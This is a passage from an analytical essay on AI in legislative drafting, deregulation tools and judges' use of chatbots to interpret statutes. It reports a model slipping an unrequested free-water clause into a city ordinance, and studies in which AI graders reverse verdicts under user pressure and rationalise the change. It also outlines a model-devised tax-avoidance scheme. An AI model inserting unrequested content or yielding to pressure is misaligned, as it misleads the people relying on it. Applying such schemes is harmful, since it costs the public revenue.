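Finegold's 70% and the Transportation Department's 80% to 90% are estimates of how much of a text a model can produce, not how much work it saves. A model might write 90% of a bill and leave the hardest decisions in the other 10%, and a person still has to check the part it wrote. Politico's adviser estimated the hours needed to reach a finished bill, and by that estimate, starting from an AI draft took longer than starting with no draft.

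These estimates also come from different models and very different prompts. The Porto Alegre draft is from 2023, so it isn't evidence of what current models can do. Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute told Politico in August 2026 that AI is "not capable of drafting legislation that you would want to enact into law". That is an expert's judgement of the drafts people have been sending, many of which presumably came from short requests typed into a general chatbot. We can't infer from it what an experienced attorney could get from the best available model by giving it the current Code, the office's drafting manual and a page of policy instructions.

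The House is in a good position to test how AI drafts affect attorneys' hours and errors. Staff in Burke's office are evaluating Microsoft Copilot for tasks such as legal research, and Wilson asked Congress for $50,000 so the office could test AI tools. With that money, it could take 40 finished requests, remove the names and give each to two attorneys with the same policy instructions. One would start from a blank page and the other from an AI draft. The office would record the hours each attorney spent, and a third attorney, who didn't know which version began as an AI draft, would check both for errors.

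Counting errors in the finished bills matters more than counting them in the drafts, because an AI draft with ten obvious mistakes may do less harm than one with a single plausible mistake that the attorney misses. Attorneys may also examine a polished draft less carefully than their own work. The office would have to repeat the test as models improve, since the results could go out of date within months.

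### Cheap text and scarce checkers

Suppose a drafting office receives 100 requests a month and spends eight hours on each, which makes 800 hours. Chatbots then raise the number of requests to 120, and half of them arrive with an AI draft that takes ten hours to fix. The workload becomes

(60 × 8) + (60 × 10) = 1,080 hours

which is 35% more. If each AI draft took only six hours to fix, it would save the attorney two hours, but the total would still rise to 840 hours. The office would break even only if fixing a draft took five hours and 20 minutes, a third less than writing one. AI drafts can therefore be helpful one at a time and still make the queue longer.

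Hiring more attorneys helps only slowly. Besides the rising demand for bills, Burke points to a "training bottleneck", because the attorneys who know an area of law best also have to train newcomers in it. When a team is already overloaded, a new member slows it down at first. The office avoided this in 2025 by including four of its former attorneys among 11 new hires, but there are only so many it can rehire. BPC Action (2026), the advocacy arm of the Bipartisan Policy Center, asked Congress for more money for the office because requests "have skyrocketed". The 13-month count doesn't show so steep a rise, but the fall in average experience is reason enough to provide the money.

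By April 2025 the office had also set up its first "formatting only" track, for clients who supply their own text and don't want legal review. Burke's reasoning is sensible, since some bills exist mainly to make a point and will never become law, and skipping their review frees attorneys to work on bills that might. But the track could also give a chatbot's draft the official layout of a House bill when no lawyer has read it, and other members would have no easy way to tell. Years later, someone may copy the draft's definition of "State" into a bill that does pass.

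Software can do part of the checking. The office's Comparative Print Suite shows how a bill would change the US Code, and returns an error when it can't place a change with confidence. It would flag an amendment to a section that doesn't exist, but not the hospital exemption, because section 21 exists. Charlotte Lee, who helped design the tool, complained to Politico that members and interest groups can write bills with commercial AI while the office's attorneys can't use it. The Copilot evaluation may start to change that.

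The office will still need to know what each bill is for, whatever tools it gets, and the people who send the drafts could tell it. A member's office that submits AI-written text could attach a page in its own words saying what the bill should do, who should benefit, and which provisions the model added. This would take a staffer perhaps half an hour, and an attorney could start from the page instead of guessing. In Porto Alegre, the page would have listed one provision added by the model, the free water.

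## Whether AI will make law more complex or simpler

A language model can add an unrequested clause to a water ordinance, but it can also read a whole legal code and list the clauses that no longer serve a purpose. Legislators and lobbyists have reasons to write more detailed law when AI makes drafting easier, while a few governments have already used AI to look for rules to remove.

### Why legislators may want more detail

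Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, expect AI to make US statutes more complex, because many legislators already want more detail than their staff can write. A Congress that distrusts the president can limit an agency's discretion by spelling out how it must act. They cite a study of federal laws from 1993 to 2014, which found that significant laws were 65% more complex when the two parties shared control of the government. The study measured complexity by how precisely a law set out which agencies and officials would share power to carry it out. Sanders and Schneier also note that divided government has become normal, with seven divided Congresses out of 34 between 1900 and 1970 and 20 out of 28 since.

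In June 2024 the Supreme Court gave Congress another reason to write detailed laws when it overturned the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Congress now has to write the detail itself or say plainly that the agency may fill it in. Sanders and Schneier admit that members of Congress also like vague laws, because an agency then has to make the hard decisions.

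A shortage of drafters has limited how much detail legislators can add. State legislatures with few resources copy the most text from other states and from lobbyists, who supply it free. A part-time legislator could use an AI model to draft a bill instead of relying on a lobbyist's draft, but lobbyists could also use models to produce many more drafts.

Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea*, an essay on the United Arab Emirates' plan to use AI in lawmaking, suggests that AI could outline dozens or even thousands of special cases for each rule. It warns of "microlegislation", the political scientist Amy McKay's term for loopholes that readers may not notice until they take effect. But it also says that drafting rarely delays a law, because negotiating the content takes much longer. That makes thousands of special cases less likely, since faster drafting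 saves little time if each one has to be negotiated. The special cases most likely to multiply are those that nobody contests, including favours that nobody has noticed.

### What precision costs

In a 1974 economic analysis, Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner argued that a precise rule takes more effort to write than a vague standard, but that people can predict its effect more easily. Louis Kaplow added in 1992 that precise rules suit situations that come up often, because lawmakers do the work of writing a rule once, while people have to work out what a vague standard means each time they need it. He also pointed out that a rule with more distinctions can fit individual cases better but takes more effort to learn.

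Suppose 20,000 self-employed people have to read a rule on late tax returns. An extra condition would fit the penalty to their circumstances better, which is worth an average of $1 per person. The condition costs $50,000 to write and check, and each reader spends $2 worth of time learning it. AI cuts the cost of writing and checking to $5,000 and, if readers use it too, the reading cost to 20 cents each. The last row of the table assumes that the readers' AI misapplies the condition to one person in 100, at a cost of $100 each time.

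| | Better fit | Writing | Reading | Mistakes | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | +$20,000 | −$50,000 | −$40,000 | $0 | −$70,000 |
| AI for drafters only | +$20,000 | −$5,000 | −$40,000 | $0 | −$25,000 |
| AI for drafters and readers | +$20,000 | −$5,000 | −$4,000 | $0 | +$11,000 |
| The same, with mistakes | +$20,000 | −$5,000 | −$4,000 | −$20,000 | −$9,000 |

Without AI, even a legislature that ignored its readers' time would reject the condition, because it would spend $50,000 on drafting to gain $20,000. If AI cut the drafting cost to $5,000, the same legislature would add the condition, causing a net loss of $25,000 once readers' time is counted. The high cost of drafting used to protect readers from conditions like this, although nobody designed it to. Lowering the cost of reading can make the condition worthwhile, but only if readers' AI tools are accurate and nearly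 everyone has one.

A penalty might depend on ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the taxpayer was in hospital, had just started trading or had lost records in a flood. Those facts can combine in 1,024 ways. But if any one of them excuses the taxpayer completely, the drafter only needs to list ten excuses, and the taxpayer can stop reading at the first one that applies.

But a drafter could also set a different penalty for each combination. At 15 minutes an entry, a person would need 256 hours to write that schedule, so few people would propose it. A model could write it in minutes, and the carpenter wouldn't have to read it, because software could ask her ten questions and show her the one entry that applies.

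The legislators who vote on the schedule are responsible for all 1,024 entries. Reading them at two minutes each would take 34 hours. An entry that waived the penalty for a combination of facts true of only one company would look like all the others. AI may therefore make detailed rules much easier to follow, but not much easier for legislators to check before approving them.

### Instructions for one person at a time

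In 2017, the law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett described an extreme version of this idea, the microdirective, which is an instruction that software generates for one person in one situation. *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance* (Günther, 2026) quotes their example of a speed limit of 51.2 miles per hour for a driver with twelve years' experience on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m. The legislature would set only a goal, such as safe and smooth traffic, and the software would adjust the limit as conditions changed.

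Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat proposed something similar in their 2021 book on personalised law. They compare it to medicine, where doctors fit the treatment to the patient. A court would judge a careless driver by a standard of care suited to that driver, shoppers would have different rights to return goods, and a criminal penalty would depend on the profit the offender hoped to make.

A microdirective takes almost no effort to read, because the carpenter only has to glance at her dashboard to see that her speed limit is 51.2. But legibility also includes being able to predict how a rule will apply, and she can't work out the night before what her limit will be. That hardly matters on the road, but it would matter a great deal in tax, where she has to price a job in March and might not learn her personal rate until December.

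Günther, a legal scholar in Frankfurt, argues that perfect laws and perfect compliance are both false ideals. If the legislature sets only goals, he says, the executive in effect makes the law, because it deals with individual circumstances. Sanders and Schneier instead expect legislators to take power from the executive. Both could happen, because detail in a statute limits an agency's discretion, while detail that software generates from a goal comes from whoever runs the software.

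Günther also worries that the state would know everyone's directives while each citizen knew only their own, so people could no longer put themselves in one another's place and solidarity would break down. This would be a problem even if every directive were fair. A driver with a limit of 51.2 can't tell whether it is too low without knowing what other drivers get, and she has nobody to complain with. The government could publish the formula and a sample of anonymous directives, but few drivers could follow such a complicated formula.

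He also warns that people who only follow instructions will lose the ability to make moral judgements. This is harder to assess. He offers no evidence that it has happened, and drivers have obeyed traffic lights for a century without much reflection. He accepts that this is a question of degree, and says it would be hard to object to a car that slows itself to the speed limit or won't start for a drunk driver.

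### AI that searches for loopholes

Detailed rules also give people more ways to avoid them. In *The Coming AI Hackers*, a 2021 essay that Kolt quotes, Schneier imagines an AI system that has all the world's laws and financial information and the single goal of "maximum profit legally". He expects it to find new loopholes, including some too complicated for people ever to notice.

Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, tested how well language models could devise tax-avoidance schemes. They reconstructed 36 known US schemes, most of them from the IRS's public list of abusive transactions. For each, they gave two models the relevant law, the taxpayer's background and the goal, and asked for a scheme. A tax expert judged that OpenAI's o1-preview produced a working scheme in 11 of 36 attempts and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 in seven.

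One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. It uses a shared investment fund that holds two opposite bets, so that one loses exactly what the other gains. Suppose the taxpayer owns 90% of the fund when it sells the losing bet at a $100 loss, and so can claim $90. Other investors then put in money, which shrinks the taxpayer's share to 10%. Later in the same year the fund sells the winning bet at a $100 gain, and the taxpayer reports only $10 of it. The fund has broken even, but the taxpayer has a net $80 loss to set against other income.

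Models did worse at recognising schemes that fail. Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each of the 36 schemes so that it could no longer work, then asked models whether the altered schemes were legally viable. The three reasoning models they tested, all from 2025, each accepted between 12 and 20 of them. A tax agency that relied on such a model would waste much of its time on false leads, and a taxpayer who relied on one could face penalties.

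Models from 2024 wrote these schemes, and a tax adviser using today's far more capable models could probably achieve much higher success rates. The results of *TaxPraBen* (2026), a test of Chinese tax practice on which all 19 models struggled with calculation and tax reasoning, probably also understate what current models can do.

In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles (2025) turned legal rules into code and had simulated taxpayers try different sequences of actions, looking for those that produced unusually large financial gains. Their prototype exposed a loophole in a case study. The main obstacle was converting the law into code, which even the larger language models did poorly.

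An adviser needs only one scheme that works, while a tax agency has to look for all of them. But a legislature can close a loophole for everyone at once, and it can search a bill for loopholes before anyone has invested money in exploiting them. Such a search might have caught the flaws in the wording of the 2017 tax act that led to two of the 36 schemes. Blair-Stanek and colleagues shared all their schemes with researchers at the tax authority but published only five, to avoid helping people who want to use them.

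Patches also make the law longer. Congress had already restricted paired bets of this kind, and the new scheme gets around the restriction by selling both halves in the same tax year. Another patch would add another condition, and the next search could be for a way around it. If both sides search faster, the tax code could grow quickly while people avoid as much tax as before. A legislature could instead ban any transaction whose main purpose is to avoid tax, as many countries do. Such a rule is much shorter, but it leaves honest taxpayers less sure of what they may do.

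### Finding law that nobody needs

A legislature has to find obsolete law before it can remove it. In 1982 the US Justice Department tried to count federal crimes, and after two years its lawyers could only guess that there were roughly 3,000. *What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) introduces an AI system for this kind of search, called STARA (Statutory Research Assistant). It splits a legal code into passages and attaches the headings, definitions and opening words that each passage depends on. A language model then classifies each passage by whether it fits the researcher's description. The added context matters, because a stripped-down version was right about only 58% of the passages it flagged as crimes.

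| Search | Already known | Newly found | Flagged results that were right | Known items it found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sections creating federal crimes | 1,469 | 514 | 98% | 99.8% |
| Sections requiring reports to Congress | 1,449 | 5,365 | 96% | 99.5% |
| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 33 | 94% | 100% |

The search for commissions took 20 minutes and cost 86 cents in computing, compared with an estimated $3,000 in staff time. General AI research tools did far worse on federal crimes. The best found 14% of the known sections, and a legal tool from Westlaw listed 121 provisions that don't exist.

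The accuracy figures come from 50 hand-checked results in each search, and the last column omits any provisions that both STARA and earlier researchers missed. At 96% accuracy, about 270 of the 6,814 sections on reports would be false alarms, so a person still has to check each section before anybody repeals it. An earlier version of the paper reported 2,305 sections on crimes, which was too high because the researchers had counted some sections more than once.

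San Francisco has used STARA to draft a repeal. Apolitical's *How San Francisco used AI to clean up its municipal code* reports that one city department asked the City Attorney's Office which of its reporting duties were out of date, and the office extended the question to the whole city. City Attorney David Chiu then consulted the departments about what the search had found, according to Stanford RegLab's *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (2025). The resulting 351-page ordinance would eliminate or merge more than a third of 528 required reports. Chiu said his office would probably never have attempted the project without STARA (quoted in BABL AI's *Stanford AI Tool Targets Government “Policy Sludge” in Reform Push*).

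Finding an obsolete duty doesn't guarantee that anyone will remove it. The Federal Reserve still files a required annual report to Congress on obstacles to the circulation of $1 coins. The government had stopped making those coins for circulation by 2012, and the Federal Reserve has recommended ending the report ever since. No search tool can help here, because Congress has known about the problem for more than a decade and hasn't acted.

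### Virginia's count of requirements

Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, launched an AI review of the state's regulations in July 2025. The *End of Administration Report* (2026) from Virginia's Office of Regulatory Management says that agencies "streamlined" 35.7% of 335,511 regulatory requirements during his four-year term and cut 49.7% of the words in guidance documents.

Virginia made most of these cuts before the AI review began. By then, agencies had already cut requirements by 26.8% and guidance by 47.9%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Virginia expands use of AI to cut red tape under Youngkin order*. An adviser to the company that supplied the AI told Reason that Virginia had until then gone through its regulations line by line. Even if AI were responsible for every later cut, it would account for only about nine of the 35.7 percentage points for requirements and two of the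 49.7 for guidance. Its true share is probably smaller, because the final report says agencies had only begun to act on the AI's suggestions for guidance.

The count also measures how much regulations demand, which is different from how hard they are to understand. When a state board cut the required training for cosmetologists from 1,500 hours to 1,000, it got credit for removing a third of a requirement, though the rule became no shorter or clearer. The housing department, which accounts for 40% of the statewide reduction, got credit for building-code changes based on how much they would lower the cost of a new house.

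Some of Virginia's changes did make the law more legible. Agencies removed more than 57,000 requirements found in outside documents that regulations had made binding. Many of these requirements were no longer enforced, so removing them brought the published rules closer to those enforced in practice. Late in the project, the AI supplier also built a tool to extract the binding parts of such documents, some of which people have to pay to read, so that agencies could move them into the public code. This would make the code longer but the law easier to find.

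Reeve Bull, who ran the office, explains in *AI-Empowered Regulatory Reform* that the AI also sorted requirements by whether a statute demanded them, only allowed them or perhaps didn't authorise them. Officials then reviewed the results. The final report warns that regulations often cite their statutes incompletely, which can cause false alarms, but it doesn't say how often this happened. In June 2026, Youngkin's successor, Abigail Spanberger, rescinded the order behind the AI review. Her own order, *Development and Review of State Agency Regulations* (2026), still requires regulations to be "clearly written and easily understandable".

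### A federal tool that favoured deletion

In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, planned a much larger removal. It wanted an AI tool to examine about 200,000 federal regulations and expected to delete about half, according to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, which cites the Washington Post. The housing department had already used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections in under two weeks. One employee there said the tool made several errors.

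FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes the instructions to housing staff. The tool would recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each rule, and staff would make the final decision. But they had to treat deletion as "the default case" and explain in writing if they disagreed. Keeping a rule therefore took more work than deleting it, and a tired official could approve a deletion by doing nothing.

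DOGE claimed that the tool would cut the time needed to make rules by at least 90%. It estimated, for example, that staff took 36 hours to review 100,000 public comments and that the tool would take 2.4 hours. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that such reviews often took weeks, which makes the 36-hour figure doubtful. Neither outlet gives an error rate, and FedScoop's source couldn't tell whether the department had rescinded any rule because of the tool.

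Deleting a regulation can make the law shorter but harder to predict. Suppose a tax statute allows late filing with a "reasonable excuse", and a regulation adds that a week in hospital counts as one. Without the regulation, taxpayers would still have to file on time, but a taxpayer who filed late after a week in hospital would no longer know whether she was excused, and she might have to go to court to find out.

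### Which way the law is likely to go

AI is most likely to simplify law where the people burdened by a rule can also start the process of removing it. In San Francisco, city departments had to write the reports, one of them asked for help, and the city attorney could put all the changes into one ordinance. Reporting duties, defunct commissions and unenforced requirements are good candidates for removal elsewhere, because few people will fight to keep them.

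Tax, benefits and financial regulation are more likely to become more complex. A company that wants an exception knows exactly how much it would gain, while each reader spends only a few extra minutes on the added text, so the company will lobby harder than the readers will complain. Drafters may also have their own reasons to propose needless complexity, as Morelli and Foarta's model suggests. A divided government makes this worse, because its legislators have more reason to write detailed instructions and find it harder to agree on what to repeal.

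AI will probably make law more complex unless governments deliberately use it to remove rules. Removing rules is harder than adding an exception, which needs only a sponsor and a majority that doesn't object. Someone has to order a search for rules to repeal, check the results and win a vote on a long list. This is a judgement based on incentives, because nobody has yet measured how much complexity AI drafting has added.

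Better tools for readers could strengthen the trend toward complexity. If a carpenter's software handles a tax code with thousands of exceptions, she, her accountant and her representative have less reason to complain about them. Legislators would hear fewer demands for a simpler code, and people without reliable software would have to cope with the more complex one.

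## When judges and lawyers ask AI what a statute means

Suppose a state requires a licence for anyone paid to do "landscaping", and a family hires a carpenter to install an in-ground trampoline. The carpenter can read the statute in a minute, but whether she needs a licence depends on whether a court would count the job as landscaping. Some judges have begun to ask chatbots such questions.

*Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024) raised the same question about an insurance policy. The policy covered "landscaping", and its holder faced a claim over an in-ground trampoline. Federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom had a clerk ask ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and then whether installing such a trampoline counted. ChatGPT and Google's Bard both answered yes. Newsom described the exchange in a concurrence, the separate opinion of a judge who agrees with the result.

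### How a model gets to "yes"

A language model on its own generates an answer one word at a time, without looking up the word in question. As Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) explain in *Generative Misinterpretation*, it converts the prompt (the text a user types) into numbers and calculates how likely each possible next word is. After "have a nice", for example, one OpenAI model gave "day" a probability of 47.7% and "weekend" 9.8%. The software then picks a word partly at random, favoring likelier words, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Asking the same question twice can therefore produce two different answers.

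Grimmelmann and colleagues put Newsom's two questions to GPT-3.5 and got the opposite result, that the trampoline was "not typically considered landscaping". The difference came from the first answer. GPT-3.5 defined landscaping in much the same way each time, with a list of examples such as paths and fences. A yes to the trampoline question was three times as likely as a no when that list ended in "or other features", and about five times as likely, a 71% increase, when it ended in "or other elements". The carpenter's licence could depend on which ending the software produced by chance, even though no reader would think the endings change what landscaping means.

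### The case for asking a chatbot

US judges often give words in legal texts their ordinary meaning, the one ordinary English speakers would understand. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts's remark that polling 100 such speakers would probably be the most useful way to find that meaning.

Courts can seldom afford a poll. Newsom argues that a language model can help instead because it has learned from a wide range of writing, from novels and dissertations to gossip columns and comment threads. He also thinks the method is more open than using a dictionary. Judges can pick the dictionary definition they like and rarely explain the choice. If a judge publishes every question put to the model and every answer it gave, readers can check them.

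A few months later Newsom tried a more careful version in *United States v. Deleon*. A robber had pointed a gun at a cashier, and federal sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence if anyone was "physically restrained". Newsom asked GPT, Claude and Gemini for the phrase's ordinary meaning ten times each. The 30 answers differed in detail but had a common core, the use of tangible force. That seems to exclude a robber who only points a gun, but the court applied the longer sentence. In *Snell* the court decided the case without ruling on "landscaping", so neither result depended on a chatbot's answer.

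Newsom drew on the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman. Their *Generative Interpretation* (2023; published in a law review in 2024) proposes giving a model the whole contract and, in some cases, examining the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. In one case study, the length of a marriage under a prenuptial agreement depended on when a spouse filed for divorce, and the wife had filed twice, years apart. Arbel and Hoffman asked an OpenAI model, davinci-003, which filing counted. It gave the word "second" a probability of 94.72% and "first" 0.68%.

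Arbel and Hoffman recommend models as a cheap aid for courts that can't pay for surveys or experts, not to replace judges. A good reason to want such an aid is that experiments on judges and laypeople have found a "false consensus bias", in which people overestimate how many others share their reading of a contract. A judge who feels sure that everyone would call a trampoline landscaping may be wrong about how others use the word.

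In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested how OpenAI's GPT-4o decides a whole case. They gave it a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The appeal had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Students had responded the same way, while the judges had been swayed by sympathy. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges, but none worked.

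Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), compared GPT with judges on a technical question about which jurisdiction's law governed a case. GPT correctly applied both a precise rule and a vague standard, while the judges made errors even when applying the rule.

A carpenter trying to plan her work is better off with a judge who follows precedent and ignores sympathy. But both experiments tested whether GPT would follow law that pointed to an answer. We can learn much less from them about "landscaping", where the law doesn't settle the point. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), Posner and Saran conclude that AI should support human judgement rather than replace judges.

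### What happens when the question changes

Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert asked ChatGPT Newsom's trampoline question 100 times. *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that 68 answers were a plain yes, 18 were that the trampoline could be landscaping but not in the traditional sense, and 14 were that it could be under certain conditions.

None of these is a flat no, so the answers are more consistent than they may look. They still leave plenty of room for chance. If two judges each asked once, the probability that one would get a plain yes and the other a qualified answer is

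2 × 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.44

A lawyer could exploit this by asking repeatedly. In five tries, a lawyer who wanted a qualified answer to quote would have an 85% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.68⁵), and opposing counsel would almost certainly get a plain yes.

Newsom's precautions, repeating the question and publishing the results, deal with much of this problem, so Waldon and colleagues looked for a bias that would remain despite them. They used Ministral-8B, a small model that anyone can download, and fixed its settings so that others could reproduce each answer exactly. When they asked it Newsom's question, it answered that a trampoline could be considered a form of landscaping. When they added "If not, what would you call it?", it answered that a trampoline is not typically considered landscaping. A judge could add those words out of curiosity. Waldon and colleagues present this as a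 demonstration on one small model and accept that larger models may be harder to sway.

Purushothama and colleagues ran a much larger test, using 138 insurance disputes that more than 1,300 American English speakers had already judged, about 30 per dispute. They put each dispute to 15 models in nine wordings, such as asking whether the person was covered, whether the person was not covered, or whether the model agreed that the person was covered. The models ranged from the tiny GPT-2 to GPT-4, and most came from the open Llama, OLMo, Mistral and Gemma families. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same judgement under all nine wordings. Three models gave the same answer to every dispute when asked the basic yes-or-no question.

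GPT-4 came closest to the human answers. With a cut-off chosen to fit those answers, its probabilities matched the majority's view 83% of the time, while always answering "covered" would have matched it 61% of the time. In one case where GPT-4 differed from the majority, a sculptor's bathtub cracked and leaked paint through the floor. Her policy covered an escape of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people did.

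Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) tested fewer questions in far more wordings, using 2,000 paraphrases of each of five scenarios from Arbel and Hoffman. Purushothama and colleagues report that Choi found wording considerably affected the answers across several models and training methods.

Grimmelmann and colleagues went back to the prenuptial agreement and changed one thing at a time, with the results in this table.

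| What changed | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A later version of the model | davinci-003, then GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | "Second" favoured by more than 100 to 1 | "First" favoured by more than 2 to 1 |
| "The … filing" became "the date of the … filing" | GPT-3.5 | "First" twice as likely | "Second" five times as likely |
| The order of two multiple-choice options | Claude 3 Sonnet | Option A, "first", 96% | Option A, "second", 94% |
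| The spouses swapped names | GPT-4o | Chose "second" at once 23.5% of the time | Chose "second" at once 47.3% of the time |

The last row is the most troubling for a court. A judge can learn to shuffle the options, but nobody would think to check whether swapping the names Jennie and Mark between the spouses changes the answer.

The results also depended on technical settings. Arbel and Hoffman had measured how closely a model associated an insurance clause with natural and man-made causes of flooding. Grimmelmann and colleagues changed two settings in the code, each to a reasonable alternative, and the four combinations gave four different results.

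In four of the eight cases that Scher (2026) tested in *Beyond Words*, GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, about whether a legal text was ambiguous. Eight cases is a small sample, and it is unclear whether the model or the court was wrong, since a court can misjudge how ordinary people read a text.

### Whether newer models are steadier

These results come mostly from models released in 2024 or earlier, and today's are far more capable. Even among the older models, better ones showed some improvement. GPT-4 gave the same judgement under at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of Purushothama and colleagues' 138 disputes, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to follow instructions did so in 80. For one of the nine wordings, the model had to say whether it disagreed that the person was not covered, which would confuse many people as well. The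 researchers also chose mostly models with little training beyond predicting text and following instructions, because they wanted to test the claim that training on a vast amount of text is enough.

Nobody appears to have repeated the legal studies on models from late 2026. Carissa Chen's larger test also used an earlier generation of models. She sent more than 800,000 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and found that their answers were inconsistent over time, according to Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges*.

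Research outside law suggests that the problem persists. Raff and Zhang (2026) built an 880-item test of whether 25 models that grade other models' work keep the same verdict when someone rewords the request. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) reports that AI graders often reverse a verdict when a user challenges it, especially if the user claims authority. A lawyer who tells a chatbot that trampolines are never landscaping puts similar pressure on it.

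Better models will probably stop favoring an option just because it is listed first. Variation on borderline words may be harder to remove, because some of it reflects real disagreement about what the words mean. If 60 people in 100 would say the trampoline counts as landscaping, a model that always answers yes is consistent, but its answers don't show that the other 40 disagree.

### Whether the answer measures ordinary meaning

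*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) identifies two assumptions behind Newsom's question: that "landscaping" has one correct meaning and that a capable model can supply it. Most critics attack the second assumption, but the first is just as doubtful in cases that reach an appeals court, since people rarely litigate over words that everyone reads the same way.

A model's training data also reflects some speakers better than others. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) relays an example from Newsom, who asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "toboggan". It described a sled and left out the knitted cap that the word means in some regions. A court applying a local ordinance in one of those regions could get the wrong answer from a model that reflects general usage well.

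Companies then adjust their models after the initial training, partly for commercial reasons. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* that these private interests make the models unreliable authorities on what words mean. The concern is greatest when an AI company is a party to the case. Dictionary publishers have interests too, but they can't change a definition overnight in every copy a court might consult.

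Even the numbers in a model's answer can mislead. In another of Arbel and Hoffman's case studies, GPT-4 answered that there was a 90% chance policyholders would expect cover for a certain burglary. Grimmelmann and colleagues point out that "90%" was text GPT-4 had generated. They found that the model's underlying calculation had given that text a probability of about 54%. Neither figure comes from a survey of policyholders, although a judge could easily think the first does.

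### What the carpenter can predict

Supporters of AI interpretation have a strong argument from legibility. If courts used a cheap, public model, the carpenter could ask it about the trampoline before taking the job. She would know the answer without an accountant or a lawyer, and might never need to go to court.

For this to work, she would need to use the same version of the same model as the court, with the same question and documents. That is difficult because a dispute can reach a judge years after the work is done. OpenAI had withdrawn davinci-003 by the time Grimmelmann and colleagues tried to repeat the prenuptial test, and its recommended replacement favoured the other spouse's reading of the contract. If courts had relied on davinci-003, a software release would have changed the agreement's meaning without any change to its wording. Fuller's demand for stable law would then apply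 to the model as well as the statute.

A legislature could make the answer predictable by naming one model and one prompt and keeping both in use for years, but the prompt would then become part of the law. Adding "If not, what would you call it?" to the prompt could change who needs a licence, just as amending the statute could, so legislators would have to debate the prompt as they would an amendment.

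Judges who rely on the same model will also share its mistakes. Suppose 100 trial judges each have a 10% chance of misreading "landscaping", independently of one another. About ten carpenters lose cases they should have won, and an appeals court notices the problem because the rulings conflict. If all 100 judges rely on one model that misreads the word, all 100 carpenters lose and there are no conflicting rulings to reveal the error. Corbo calls this an algorithmic monoculture and warns that it can make the whole system worse even if the model is more accurate than any single judge. Kolt similarly expects that legal doctrine could become more centralised and brittle.

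The shared mistake is more predictable, however. A carpenter who knows that every court will wrongly demand a licence can buy one. Monoculture mainly makes it harder to get the law right and to notice when it has gone wrong.

A written opinion may not help her understand what happened. If a judge gets a yes from a chatbot, asks it to draft an opinion and signs the result, the opinion might discuss dictionaries and the purpose of licensing at length. It would not mention that the answer depended on the use of the word "elements" instead of "features", because neither the judge nor the chatbot would have a record of that. Her lawyer could refute every stated reason on appeal without addressing the actual cause of the decision.

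Grimmelmann and colleagues consider the deepest problem to be that a persuasive opinion is no longer fair evidence that someone worked through the issues, just as a good essay no longer shows that a student understood the course. A chatbot can write a persuasive opinion for either side on request. Research on AI grading supports their concern. *Stability vs. Manipulability* found that when AI graders reversed themselves, their new justifications often had little in common with the old ones, which suggests that the models rationalised the new verdict instead of correcting an error.

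Ebrahimi Afrouzi goes further in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, arguing that even an AI system that perfectly predicted a good judge's rulings would be unacceptable, because its rulings would come from correlations in legal texts and not from the reasons that a valid decision requires. That would matter to a losing party who wants a justification, but less to the carpenter while she is deciding whether to take the job, because what she needs then is an accurate prediction.

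### What courts and arbitrators have done

Waldon and colleagues list judges in Colombia, India and Pakistan who have used chatbots to interpret law, and others in countries including Argentina, the Netherlands and Britain who have used them for other judicial tasks. *Ross v. United States* (2025), a Washington DC case, concerned a woman convicted of animal cruelty for leaving a dog in a hot car. Judge Joshua Deahl asked ChatGPT whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for an hour and 20 minutes when it is 98 degrees outside, and got a clear yes. He was asking about the effect of heat on dogs, not the meaning of a word, and in his dissent he used the answer as a sign of what is common knowledge.

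Deahl and Newsom told readers what they had asked, but other uses came to light only after something went wrong. In October 2025 two US district judges, Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi, admitted in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley that their staff had used AI in error-ridden rulings the judges had since withdrawn. Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for research, against his chambers' policy. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help with drafting. Both said the drafts had gone out without their usual review.

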